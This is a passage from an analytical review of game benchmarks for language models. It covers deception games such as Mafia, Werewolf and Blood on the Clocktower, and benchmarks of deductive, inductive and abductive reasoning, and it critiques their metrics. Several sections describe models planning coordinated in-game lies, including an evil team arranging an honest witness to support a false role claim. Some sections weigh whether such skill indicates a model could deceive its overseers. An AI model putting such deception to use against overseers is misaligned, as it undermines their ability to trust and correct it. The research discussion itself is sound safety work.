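The number v measures how strongly the argument sways the villager, which helps the villager only if the honest player argues better. The second row shows that when the mafioso is the more convincing of the two, a villager with a high v loses more often than one who votes at random. So v differs somewhat from what most people would mean by skill at detecting lies, and modelling a villager who could see through a brilliant liar would require a different formula.

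The experiment used ten models and 14,000 games, with 100 games for each of 140 ways of assigning models to the three roles. To test the formula, Costa and Vicente fitted it to four-fifths of these assignments and predicted the mafioso's win rate in the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every assignment. The root-mean-square error was about 8.5 percentage points, compared with nearly 18 for predicting 50 percent every time. Chance alone can move the result of 100 games by about 5 points, so the formula did well for one with only three numbers per model.

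However, every assignment had the same model in at least two of the three roles. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a model playing a villager might find a copy of itself easier to believe, and the experiment didn't test the formula with a different model in each role.

Grok 3 Mini was the best detector, voting correctly in 85.7 percent of its games as the villager. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst, at 50.6 percent, about the same as a coin flip. GPT-5 Mini was best at disclosing. All ten models are now old, and the rankings are mainly interesting because small models beat larger ones in two of the three roles.

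Some of the differences have simple causes. GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round of discussion in 99.8 percent of its games as detective. Llama 3.1 8B, which came last at disclosing, went through 69.9 percent of its games as detective without revealing its role. Its score mostly reflects this failure to share the one thing that would have helped, so we learn little about how persuasive the model would have been if it had tried.

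Claude Sonnet 4's score is harder to explain. In the game that Costa and Vicente print, Claude plays Alice, the villager, and GPT-5 Mini plays both Diana, the detective, and Bob, the mafioso. Diana immediately says that she investigated Bob and he is guilty. Bob calls this suspiciously convenient but never claims to be the detective himself, which should have been strong evidence to Alice that Diana was telling the truth. If Diana was lying, the detective was either Bob, who had every reason to say so, or the dead player. (The rules exclude the dead player, because the mafioso always kills a villager, but Alice may not have known this.) In her last message Alice says she is leaning toward believing Diana, but she then votes to arrest her, and the mafioso wins.

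Alice had apparently reached the right conclusion but did not vote accordingly. If this happened often, the 50.6 percent understates how well Claude recognised lies. An evaluator could check by asking the villager, just before it votes, whom it suspects.

### Scoring individual statements

WOLF keeps the full game but scores every statement. After speaking, a player privately records whether its statement was deceptive and, if so, classifies the deception as leaving something out, distorting a fact, changing the subject or inventing something. The other players each privately record whether they think the statement was deceptive and give a suspicion score from 0 to 1. In principle, these records can measure lying and detecting lies separately, even when the game's outcome doesn't distinguish them.

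The program also keeps a running suspicion of each player:

new suspicion = 0.7 × latest score + 0.3 × previous suspicion

If an observer starts at 0.5 and scores a statement 0.9, the running score rises to 0.78. If the next statement scores 0.2, the running score drops to 0.37, below where it began. A lie therefore has little effect on the running score once the speaker has followed it with a couple of harmless statements, whereas a careful human player might remember the lie for the rest of the game.

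According to the paper's abstract, the 100 games contained 7,320 statements, and werewolves were deceptive in 31 percent of their turns. Observers judged 52 percent of statements correctly, and when they called a statement deceptive, they were right 71 to 73 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models lie often but detect lies only moderately well.

The paper's own tables don't support these figures. They cover 324 statements, although 100 games at the stated average of 32.4 would give 3,240. In the tables, werewolves marked 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive, which is 76 percent, not 31. Villagers, who have little reason to lie, marked 107 of 150, or 71 percent, so the label must cover much more than lying. Agarwal and colleagues mention that villagers often counted hedging and cautious omissions as deceptive.

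This also changes what the detection scores mean. In the table of observers' judgements, speakers had marked 72 percent of the statements as deceptive, so an observer who called every statement deceptive would have been right 72 percent of the time. That is higher than the reported accuracy of 52 percent and equal to the reported precision. (The counts in that table give an accuracy of 57 percent.) In another table, observers flagged 51 percent of the statements that speakers called truthful and only 40 percent of outright inventions. At most, these results show that the observers couldn't guess how speakers would label their own statements.

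A score that relies on the speaker's own label has the same weakness as GameArena's replayed lists. The roles recorded by the game program are a better reference. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (2025), a thesis about the board game Secret Hitler, uses such a reference for detection in one of its measures, *role identification accuracy*. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures something closer to persuasion by comparing what observers believe about the accuser and the accused before and after an accusation. This could show, for instance, that an accusation hurt the accuser more than the accused, which WOLF's label of "deceptive" or "not deceptive" would not show.

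### Turning human games into questions

Song and colleagues kept teammates from affecting a model's score by giving every model the same positions from games between people. They collected more than 80 games from a televised Werewolf competition and found moments when the most valuable player on the winning side did something decisive. The model gets the information that was public at that moment and a question with nine possible answers. The correct answer paraphrases what the player did.

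One question puts the model in the place of a werewolf who can kill twice in one night once all the other werewolves are gone. The correct choice is to hint that a fellow werewolf should reveal himself and leave the game, while publicly identifying the two most dangerous opponents. The wrong answers include attacking a player over an old accusation and splitting the vote.

This turns the game into a fixed question set, so a weak partner can't lower a model's score, and the evaluator can test different abilities separately. The questions cover inferring roles, choosing a strategy, reasoning about deception, choosing a persuasive statement and weighing alternative actions. But the model no longer has to invent a lie or defend it when somebody objects. The answer key also assumes that the winner's choice was the best one, though several others might also have worked.

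| Model | Average on the questions | Same vote as the human player | Identifying opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.720 | 0.733 | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.614 | 0.642 | 0.434 |
| GPT-5 | 0.603 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.602 | 0.782 | 0.580 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.317 | 0.364 | 0.496 |

Song and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano's 0.317 as close to random, but guessing among nine answers would give 0.11.

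Gemini's lead of more than ten points on the questions may not reflect ability alone, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped to write them, including the wrong answers. A model may more easily reject wrong answers that it would have produced itself. The other two columns come from the record of the games, and Gemini leads in neither. GPT-5 was the best at identifying opponents.

The researchers also rewrote the players' speeches as neutral summaries to test whether persuasive language was misleading the models. Scores for voting and identifying opponents rose by about 7 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by only 1 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. This suggests that some models detect lies badly partly because they are too easily swayed by how people talk. The summaries also made R1 and Flash about 5 percent worse on the nine-option questions, presumably because the rewriting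 also removed useful clues.

### Are models harder to catch than people?

Most of these scores compare models with each other. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) tried to compare models with people. They ran 35 games of Mafia in which GPT-4o controlled all ten players, two of them mafiosi, and took 28 games from an existing collection of online games between people. GPT-4 Turbo then read the daytime conversations, without being told each player's role, and named two suspects. The researchers took lower accuracy to mean that the mafiosi had deceived better.

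| | GPT-4o's games | People's games |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafioso | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| The same by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both mafiosi | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| The same by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived more effectively than people, but the evidence is weak. The judge read each game up to the end of the first day, then up to the end of the second, and so on, so the percentages come from 111 transcripts of model games and 87 of human games. The gap of 6.3 points in the first row would have a standard error of about 7 points even if the transcripts were independent, and they aren't, because the same game appears up to four times. By the fourth day the result had reversed. The judge named at least one mafioso in 78 percent of the model games and 62.5 percent of the human ones, though only 17 games lasted that long.

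The conversations also differed greatly in length. The average GPT-4o game had 269 messages of 110 words each, and the average human game had 73 messages of 6 words, so the judge had about 70 times as much text to read. Kao and colleagues argue that the length can't have overwhelmed the judge, because it did better when it had more days to read. But later days also add votes and deaths, which are useful evidence, and the improvement doesn't show that 110-word messages are as easy to judge as short ones.

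Detection also depends on the innocent players. The judge has to tell mafiosi from bystanders, so if GPT-4o's bystanders sound evasive, its mafiosi will be hard to pick out even if they don't lie particularly well. In one game the judge suspected an innocent player, Ronny, because he seemed to be deflecting attention onto others.

### Teams made of copies of one model

Another way to deal with teammates of different ability is to have one model play the whole team. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) did this with Blood on the Clocktower. In this game, each player has a unique role with special abilities, and dead players can keep talking (Clocktower Radio, *How It Works*). The evil team includes a Demon, who kills at night, and the good team tries to execute the Demon by day.

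Patel ran 386 games in which copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the strongest model. Its rating was about 430 points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which means it would win about 92 percent of games between them.

One of Astra's wins on the evil side shows that play has moved well beyond denying guilt and accusing someone else. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that gets information about who is evil. Its teammate the Baron, whose power worked even after death, privately suggested that the Demon accuse it of being evil. The good team, played by Claude Opus 5.5, executed the Baron. A good player who could learn an executed player's role then truthfully confirmed that the Baron had been evil. The good players concluded that the Demon really was the Investigator,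 trusted it for the rest of the game, and lost.

They had reasoned sensibly, and their information was true because the evil team had arranged for an honest witness to support its lie. The loss is evidence that Astra can plan a deception that depends on what other players will later discover, but it is hardly evidence that Opus 5.5 is poor at detecting lies in general.

The LessWrong post on One Night Ultimate Werewolf found no such progress among the models of early 2026. It reports 100 games with Gemini 3 Flash in every seat, then replays of the same deals with a stronger model as the werewolves. In the results it lists, the werewolves won 41 percent of the time with Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 alike, although the stronger models won a different set of games.

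The two findings may be compatible. Astra is a later model, and Clocktower's days of questioning give it more material for planning than five rounds of messages would. In the Werewolf test only the werewolves changed, whereas in Clocktower a stronger model also benefits from better teammates and from its games on the good side. Copies of a model may also coordinate better with each other than with other players, as the embedding players did in Decrypto.

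If all the good players are copies of one model and all the evil players are copies of another, a good player could also spot opponents by their writing style. In the Werewolf test, a stronger model's messages might likewise stand out among Flash's and cancel the benefit of better lies. Hiding the models' names, as the post describes, doesn't prevent this. Nothing shows that it happened, but an evaluator could rule it out by having one model rewrite all the messages in the same style.

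Kaggle's Game Arena, which is unrelated to GameArena, added Werewolf in February 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places and that both models detected mismatches between players' public claims and their votes. A model's rank also depends on following the reply format because, according to *Game Arena* (2026), a player forfeits its turn if the program repeatedly fails to read its replies.

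Those places are now out of date, and the platform's newer ranking doesn't replace them because it leaves out Werewolf. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks 39 models over ten other games, including poker, bargaining and a word-association game. It scores every episode as a win, loss or draw between two models. That works for team games if one model plays each team, but not for a game among eight different models, which may be why the paper excludes Werewolf.

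### Unable to lie or unwilling?

A model can do badly as a werewolf because it doesn't know how to deceive the others or because its training has made it reluctant to, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. GPT-5-mini announced that it was a werewolf, while Gemini 3 Flash, given the same cards, claimed to be a villager. The LessWrong post attributes GPT-5-mini's announcement to incompetence, and the rest of GPT-5-mini's game supports this explanation, since several players overlooked obvious implications of the rules. But a model that preferred to tell the truth would have made the same announcement.

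Multiple-choice questions could help to separate inability to deceive from reluctance, because a model can choose the most effective bluff from a list without deceiving anybody. If a model does well on such questions but rarely bluffs when it plays, reluctance becomes a more likely explanation, though the model might also be worse at inventing bluffs than at recognising them. Reading its private reasoning during the game would provide further evidence, especially if the model considered a good lie and rejected it as dishonest.

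Lying well in a game doesn't show that a model is inclined to lie elsewhere. WOLF instructs the werewolves to mislead the other players, and every player knows that somebody will be lying, so a werewolf's lie is no more dishonest than a bluff in poker. To find out whether a model deceives people without permission, an evaluator has to put it in a situation where it ought to be honest but has some reason not to be. Agarwal and colleagues cite research of this kind in which models often deceived under pressure, no matter how truthful they had been on ordinary benchmarks.

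### Reading the scores as safety evidence

The argument for using these games in safety research is that they test a model's abilities. Kelly argues that Werewolf lets researchers examine how well a model deceives and how well it detects manipulation, without the stakes of real use. Outside a game, it can be difficult to tell whether a model was lying or mistaken, but in Mafia the program records who the mafioso is. Costa and Vicente suggest using labelled games to train systems that detect deception, and repeating the same test to track how models' abilities change.

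The ability to deceive matters even if a model has no inclination to do so, because someone may instruct it to, or its inclinations may differ from what its developers intended. Patel's results therefore matter, because they show that a team of current models can maintain a shared lie over several days of play and adapt it to new information.

It is less clear how much of this skill carries over outside the game. Players in Clocktower know all the possible roles and powers, so both the liar and the detective work with a limited set of stories. Developers would have other ways to check on a model that was hiding something from them, and the model might not know what those ways were. Studies of deceptive language have a similar limitation. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), which analyses Werewolf dialogue that models wrote in Chinese, acknowledges that the earlier research behind its measures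 does "not validate them as measures of LLM deception".

The LessWrong post, by contrast, treats weak play as reassuring. A model that wanted to deceive its overseers would need to reason about what they knew and what they might find out, and the models of early 2026 seemed bad at this. Some comfort was reasonable at the time, but a weak result is easier to overturn than a strong one. The model may have been unwilling to lie, the game may have been too short for skill to matter, and later models may be much better, as Astra was within months.

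Further training of an existing model can also change the result. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on three social games in which players coordinate with teammates and infer hidden roles. Its win rate against the much larger Gemma 3 27B rose from 33 to 81 percent on those games, and from 39 to 54 percent on three others it had not practised. Changing the prompt and similar methods added only about 6 points. Testing the original model, even with carefully chosen prompts, would have greatly underestimated how well it could learn to play.

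## Does each game test the kind of reasoning it is said to test?

Hu and colleagues say that each of GameArena's games tests one kind of inference: deduction for Akinator, abduction for Taboo and induction for Bluffing. Nobody makes such a claim about Werewolf. Leelawat and Griffin dispute two of GameArena's three labels. They think abduction dominates in Akinator, because the model has to infer the most plausible object from answers that are incomplete and often uncertain. They accept that the model generalises from a few remarks in Bluffing, but point out that it also has to explain any inconsistencies in what the player says.

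The labels are defensible. If the player says that the object needs no electricity, it can't be an electric guitar, and that step is as strict as any in the question about David. A game of Akinator contains many such steps. Hardly any realistic task involves only one kind of inference, so a label can only identify the main kind.

The trouble is that the kind that does most of the work depends on what the guesser has to go on.

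### Four objects and three kinds of inference

Neither paper includes a worked example, but a small one shows when the labels are accurate. Suppose the secret is an electric guitar, a yoga mat, a pair of nail clippers or a sextant. The guesser has this list, knows the objects well and can trust every answer. It asks whether the object needs electricity (no), whether it is mostly metal (yes) and whether people usually keep it in the bathroom (no). The answers eliminate the guitar, the mat and the clippers in turn. The reasoning is deductive because the secret must be the sextant if the premises are true.

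Now suppose the last answer is "probably no", which GameArena allows. Some people keep their nail clippers in a handbag, so the clippers are still possible. Say that a player thinking of a sextant would give this answer 90 percent of the time, and a player thinking of clippers 20 percent. If both objects were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the sextant is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82 percent

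But if players choose nail clippers five times as often as sextants, the clippers become the better guess:

(5 × 0.2) / (5 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 53 percent

The guesser is now using abduction, because it is weighing two explanations of an answer, as a reader weighs the rude cashier against the missing tortillas. Without the list, the guesser also has to think of a sextant, which is what Peirce meant by framing a hypothesis.

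The game tests induction if the answerer thinks of a rule instead of an object. The guesser names objects and learns whether each one follows the rule. Suppose the sextant and the clippers do, and the yoga mat doesn't. The rule could be "made of metal" or "has moving parts". Trying more objects will eliminate some rules, but others will always fit unless the guesser can try every object.

Akinator has no list and allows doubtful answers, so Leelawat and Griffin are right about it, although elimination still does part of the work.

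It is less clear which kind of reasoning Bluffing tests. Induction can lead to a conclusion about an unobserved case as well as to a rule, so a model that thinks "people who volunteer this much detail are usually honest" is reasoning inductively. But in the session with the middle-school teacher, the question was whether a lie or something else, such as an advanced class, better explained the claim to teach pre-calculus. The evidence was the player's remarks and the conclusion was about the player's job, which is a different sort of thing, so by Peirce's criterion Bluffing mostly tests abduction too. All three games would then mainly test abduction, and a model's scores on them would not measure the three kinds of reasoning separately.

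The kind of reasoning a game tests can also depend on the set-up. When Pedrozo and colleagues showed the guesser the remaining cities, another model had already ruled out the others, so the guesser had little left to deduce. A test of deduction should give the guesser the original list and have it rule out cities itself.

### Number guessing as a test of deduction

AR-Bench, which Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, includes a game that is much closer to pure deduction. The player has 25 rounds to find a secret four-digit number with no repeated digits, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. After each guess, a program reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. The possibilities are fixed, the replies are certain, and the game requires almost no knowledge of the world.

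AR-Bench also has detective cases and situation puzzles. These are its results for models of 2024 and early 2025, with 100 test puzzles of each type:

| Model | Numbers guessed (%) | Murderers identified (%) | Situation puzzles (similarity to the answer, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 31 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 40 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 43 | 55 |
| QwQ-32B | 1 | 57 | 49 |
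| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 62 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 54 | 63 |

The number-guessing scores are very low for a game whose replies give so much information. In one printed game, the guess was 1958 and the reply was that three digits were in the right place and none were misplaced. One of the four digits is therefore wrong, and its replacement is one of the six digits not in 1958, so this one reply leaves only 4 × 6 = 24 of the 5,040 possibilities.

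GPT-4o did not always use such replies well, even when it won. In another printed game, one guess had one digit in place and three misplaced, so only the order of the digits was left to find. Eight orders fit that reply, and any two of them agree in at most one place. A later guess had two digits in place and two misplaced, so it can't have been one of the eight orders that the earlier reply allowed. Because Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o had misunderstood the feedback in 61 percent of its failures, this guess seems more likely to have been a mistake than the kind of deliberate test of positions that good players sometimes make.

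Allowing 100 rounds instead of 25 helped only slightly, raising the share of numbers Llama 3.1 70B guessed from 8 to 18 percent. A player that simply avoided every number the replies had ruled out would finish long before round 100, so most of the remaining losses must come from poor deduction or losing track of the replies.

AR-Bench's process metric for this game measures how closely guesses resemble the secret number, rather than deduction. A guess can be very informative without resembling the secret. The metric gives each guess a quarter of a point for a digit in the right place and an eighth for a misplaced one. A random guess averages 25 percent, because each of its digits has a 1 in 10 chance of being in place and a 3 in 10 chance of being misplaced. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.0 percent after five rounds and 28.6 percent after 25, so it had learned almost nothing. GPT-4o rose from 40.6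 to 70.1 percent. To measure deduction, an evaluator could ask the model to name any number that is still possible after each reply to a guess, and check the answer with a program. This would also separate deduction from choosing the next guess, which is a planning task.

### Rule discovery as a test of induction

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known rule-discovery game in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a secret rule, and they proposed other triples to find out what it was. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" will naturally try 8, 10, 12 and get a yes. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so every triple that fits this guess will get a yes. The player has to try a triple that doesn't fit the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, to discover that it is too narrow. Six of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced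 a rule, and 21 eventually found it, according to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026).

The player uses deduction to see that 1, 2, 3 contradicts the guess, but always reaches the answer by induction, because no set of triples can prove that the rule is "any increasing numbers".

Jhaveri and colleagues gave models 80 games of this type with various number rules. In each of 45 turns, the model stated a rule and tested a triple, and it succeeded if any of its stated rules was right. Success ranged from 6 percent for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then gave the models two instructions borrowed from studies of people. One was to try a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. The other was to find two rules, the secret one and its complement. With these instructions, average success rose from 42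 to 56 percent in the six settings where models wrote out their reasoning. In the settings without written reasoning, the two-rule instruction lowered the average from 19 to 13 percent.

Models that tried more triples that didn't fit their guesses generally succeeded more often, but this can't be the whole explanation. Switching on written reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate at finding rules from 33 to 41 percent, even though its ratio of non-fitting to fitting triples fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

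Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) replaced numbers with words in *FALSIFYBENCH*, partly because models have very probably read about the 2, 4, 6 task. A model might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and have to find the rule "animal". It has 20 turns to test other sets of three or guess the rule. Of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75 percent of 100 games, and GPT-5-Nano did worst, with 12 percent. Only 27 percent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests fitted its current guess, compared with 66 to 82 percent for models not built for reasoning.

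The game's design favours testing outside the current guess. The three starting words always come from a narrow part of a broad category, so players tend to start with a guess that is too narrow, and only a test outside that guess can refute it. When the guess is broader than the rule, only a test that fits the guess can refute it. For example, if the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and a player guesses "any increasing numbers", testing 1, 2, 3 will get a no and refute the guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues recognise this and don't recommend always testing outside the guess. Still, a benchmark that rewards only one of these habits measures induction less well than one that rewards both.

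Another weakness is that the 100 games use only five different rules: animal, artifact, body part, food and plant. The only penalty for a wrong guess is a lost turn, so a player that moved from "mammal" to "vertebrate" to "animal" whenever a guess failed could do well without designing any useful tests. The models aren't told that there are only five rules, but a tendency to guess broad categories would still help them.

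Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tested language models with the card game Eleusis, in which a secret rule determines which cards a player may add to a row. The rule may be simple, such as "only red cards", or depend on earlier cards, such as "alternate between odd and even ranks". (Zendo, in which players build arrangements of small pyramids, works similarly.) Each model played three rounds with each of 26 rules, with up to 30 turns per round. A model scored more points for guessing the rule earlier and lost two points for each wrong guess.

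Gemini 3 Pro averaged 17.3 points, Claude Opus 4.5 got 17.0 and Kimi K2 got 16.2. But the score also depends on when a model commits itself. Waiting a turn costs one point, so a player that thinks its rule has probability p of being right should guess when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2

which means when p is above two-thirds. GPT-5.2 Pro waited an average of 4.6 turns after finding the right rule, and scored about 15. Hugging Face therefore also calculated a score that counts the first turn on which the model's tentative rule was right, whether or not it made a formal guess. GPT-5.2 Pro gained more than six points and Kimi K2 less than three, which puts GPT-5.2 Pro ahead. For measuring induction, this second score is clearly the better one. The first is more useful to someone who needs a model to decide when it has enough evidence.

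Hugging Face also found a good way to grade a rule when several fit the evidence. Suppose the secret rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red. Only red cards can follow, so "only red cards" makes the same predictions for the rest of the game. Grading by wording would penalise that answer even though it is a good induction. Instead, a program simulates 100 continuations from the current position and accepts any rule that agrees with the secret one throughout.

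According to Chollet (2026), the games in ARC-AGI-3 also avoid language and outside knowledge, and depend only on very basic ideas that all players should share. Working out the controls is induction, but a player also has to infer the goal and plan how to reach it. Replays help show which part went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that a common failure in 160 replays was that a model correctly saw what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. At the time, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent.

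GPT-6 Astra's later results suggest that carrying out a plan is no longer the main difficulty. ARC Prize reports that once frontier models understand how an environment works, they generally need no more actions than people do. This makes the score better evidence of how well a model discovers the rules, though the comparison covers only levels Astra completed.

### Situation puzzles and detective cases as tests of abduction

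AR-Bench's situation puzzles are hard to solve by elimination, because the player has to invent a story and the possible stories can't all be listed. In one puzzle, Emma's best friend receives a handwritten letter from Emma, dated a week after Emma's funeral. The player asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether Emma wrote the letter before the funeral, and then writes an explanation. Twenty questions has the same format, but its guesser at least knows that the answer is an object.

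The outcome metric hardly tests whether the model's story is right. It is a character-level F1 score, which combines how much of the model's answer matches the reference with how much of the reference the answer covers. "Emma wrote the letter" and "Emma never wrote the letter" contradict each other, but the second has the same 18 letters as the first plus five more. If the program only counts shared letters, the two score 2 × 18 / (18 + 23) = 88 percent. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 43 percent therefore doesn't mean that it explained 43 percent of the mystery.

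The process metric is better. Each puzzle has a set of key questions, and a model checks how many of them can be answered from the conversation so far. GPT-4o had covered 44 percent of the key questions after 25 rounds. Zhou and colleagues also report that 72 percent of its failures contained assumptions that nothing in the conversation supported, and making such assumptions is a recognisable failure of abduction.

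In the detective cases, the player questions five suspects and names the murderer. The evidence comes from people who may help or obstruct the investigation, so the player has to consider why each of them said what they did. But a random guess is right 20 percent of the time, and the player is given the suspects instead of having to come up with them.

A training experiment shows that the outcome can improve for the wrong reason. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from other cases, and its accuracy doubled from 31 to 62 percent. Yet the share of key questions that its conversations could answer fell from 43.0 to 34.8 percent. It named the murderer more often after collecting less of the relevant evidence. Zhou and colleagues think that training on free-form questions helped the model to reason. Another possibility is that it learned how these computer-written cases tend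 to give the murderer away, which would be useless in any other investigation. (The larger Llama 3.1 70B improved on both measures, so this may not apply to it.)

### Watson & Holmes

Leelawat and Griffin's own benchmark avoids the problem of multiple-choice answers by asking open questions. They adapted eleven cases from the board game *Watson & Holmes*, with a total of 37 questions, such as how exactly a character died. Each case starts with an introduction and has about 15 locations, each of which reveals a short text. The player answers all the questions after the introduction and again after every location. The researchers removed the original game's bidding and competition, so a player only has to choose where to go next and work out what happened.

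GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 0 (nothing correct) to 3 (complete). The overall score is the average of the final grade and the mean grade over all stages of the case. A player can therefore do well only by solving the case early and completely. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't average 3, because the early texts don't contain enough evidence.

Five computer science undergraduates at University College London provided the human comparison. They received an hourly wage, so they had no reason to rush, and the best player on each case got double pay. They took a median of 59 minutes per case.

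| Player | All stages | End of case | Overall | Estimated human percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average student | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 | 50 |
| Best student | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.10 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.47 | 2.14 | 1.80 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 | 98 |
| o3-pro | 1.81 | 2.46 | 2.14 | 99 |

Over nine months of 2025, the best models rose from the lower quartile of the human comparison group to about the top 5 percent. Leelawat and Griffin attribute about half of the rise to steady improvement between releases and half to the introduction of models that reason before they answer.

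The percentiles are much less certain than the scores. Five students are too few to observe a 98th percentile directly, so GPT-5's figure is an estimate. It assumes that human scores follow a normal distribution and is based on GPT-5 scoring about two standard deviations above the students' average. The 95 percent interval is the 86th to the 100th percentile, allowing for the small number of people and questions and for variation between runs. This is why the paper's abstract mentions the top 5 percent and its conclusion the top 14 percent. For GPT-4.1 the interval is 0 to 91, which is too wide to be of much use.

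GPT-5 was ahead of the best student by only 0.11 at the end of a case but by 0.50 over all stages, so its advantage came mainly from being right early. Some of this may be due to how the students approached the task, since someone who knows that 15 more clues are coming may not put much effort into the first answer. Leelawat and Griffin suggest that more discussion after the practice case might have helped the students do better early on.

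GPT-5 rated how important induction, deduction and abduction were for each question. With the full case available, none of the ratings predicted how far the models were ahead of or behind people. With only the introduction available, GPT-5's lead over people was larger on questions rated higher for induction.

This early advantage in induction is the benchmark's most interesting result about kinds of reasoning, but it is weak evidence. It is significant only at the 90 percent level, and the researchers ran this analysis because they had noticed GPT-5's surprising early lead. If the tests of the three ratings are independent, there is about a 27 percent chance that at least one would appear significant at that level by luck. The ratings also come from one of the players, and Leelawat and Griffin admit that most of the questions mix all three kinds of reasoning in ways that are hard to rate.

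Even the word "induction" is doubtful here. The paper describes GPT-5's early answers as "bold leaps supported by multiple slight clues", which sounds more like abduction. It would be induction if GPT-5 relied on what usually happens in detective stories, but then its advantage over students would be due at least partly to having read far more of them.

### Knowledge, memory and rule-following

A model's knowledge can affect its score in almost all these games. A player that has never heard of a skimmer will struggle to see what it has in common with a bat. Even in Eleusis, a card game, models found the rule "only face cards" more easily than the equally complex "only aces, twos and threes", because they already have a concept of face cards.

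Memory is another possible explanation. In *Watson & Holmes*, models did worse relative to people as the cases got longer, even though the longest had only about 4,000 words and each prompt repeated all the evidence found so far. The models apparently used the evidence less well in longer cases. In number guessing, a model that forgets an early reply will look bad at deduction. Failing to follow the rules can have the same effect, as with Mistral's missing verdicts in Bluffing. Even Huang and colleagues' trace transfer can't distinguish bad reasoning from a missing fact.

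Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2024) proposed a partial remedy in *GAMEBoT*, which has 17 models compete at eight games, including Othello, Connect Four, Pong and poker. Before each move, the model has to answer two or three smaller questions. In Surround, where players try to make each other crash into walls and trails, the model reports what is in the neighbouring cells, lists the possible moves and says whether they lead to a safe path of at least ten cells. A program calculates the right answers and compares them with the model's. To reduce the advantage of models that already know a game, the prompt also includes the rules and some strategy.

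The answers to the smaller questions can explain results that would otherwise be misleading. In Pong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score on these questions, 0.97 out of 1, but won only slightly more than it lost. It predicted correctly where the ball would go, but then tried to centre the paddle there instead of using the corner as instructed. The game couldn't always place the paddle that precisely, so the paddle wobbled and sometimes missed. From the win rate alone, Claude would have seemed poor at calculating the ball's path.

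Lin and colleagues found that results and intermediate answers generally agree, but often don't in poker. Results range from −1 to 1, and a player that moves at random scores −0.56.

| Model | Poker result | Smaller questions (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.19 | 0.68 |
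| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.23 | 0.47 |

Llama 3.1 70B sometimes mistook two pair for a full house, bet aggressively and lost all its chips, so a few errors ruined an otherwise decent record. Gemini-Pro and Mistral Nemo did well despite getting hardly any of the smaller questions right. They may have been lucky or bet sensibly without doing the calculations. They may also have failed to write their answers in the required format, in which case the score on those questions would measure how well they followed formatting rules.

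Checking the steps also changes what the game tests. When two copies of GPT-4o played noughts and crosses, the copy with the detailed prompt won 18 of 20 matches against a copy that only had to name its move. *GAMEBoT* therefore partly measures how well a model applies a method it has just learned. Checking the steps also works only where a program can calculate the right answer. It would work very well for number guessing, but not for Emma's letter, because no program can calculate which stories would explain it.

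### The labels on fixed question sets

Question sets have the same problem with labels. In two of the benchmarks that Leelawat and Griffin review, *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2023) and *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025), a model reads a mystery and names the culprit. Del and Fishel call this abductive reasoning in their title, while Leelawat and Griffin describe *WHODUNIT* as a test of deductive reasoning. Abduction is the better label for both, unless the text rules out every other suspect.

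Exam questions also vary in the kind of reasoning they test. ReClor, which researchers commonly list as a test of logical or deductive reasoning, includes questions about what an argument assumes. The solver has to find an unstated premise that would make the argument work, which is closer to looking for an explanation than to drawing a conclusion.

The four-object example suggests checking whether the solver gets all the candidates, whether the premises are certain and whether the secret is a rule. By these standards, the question about David, the story about Carl and the coloured grids test the kinds of reasoning they are said to test, although Carl's story tests only one part of abduction, the weighing of explanations.

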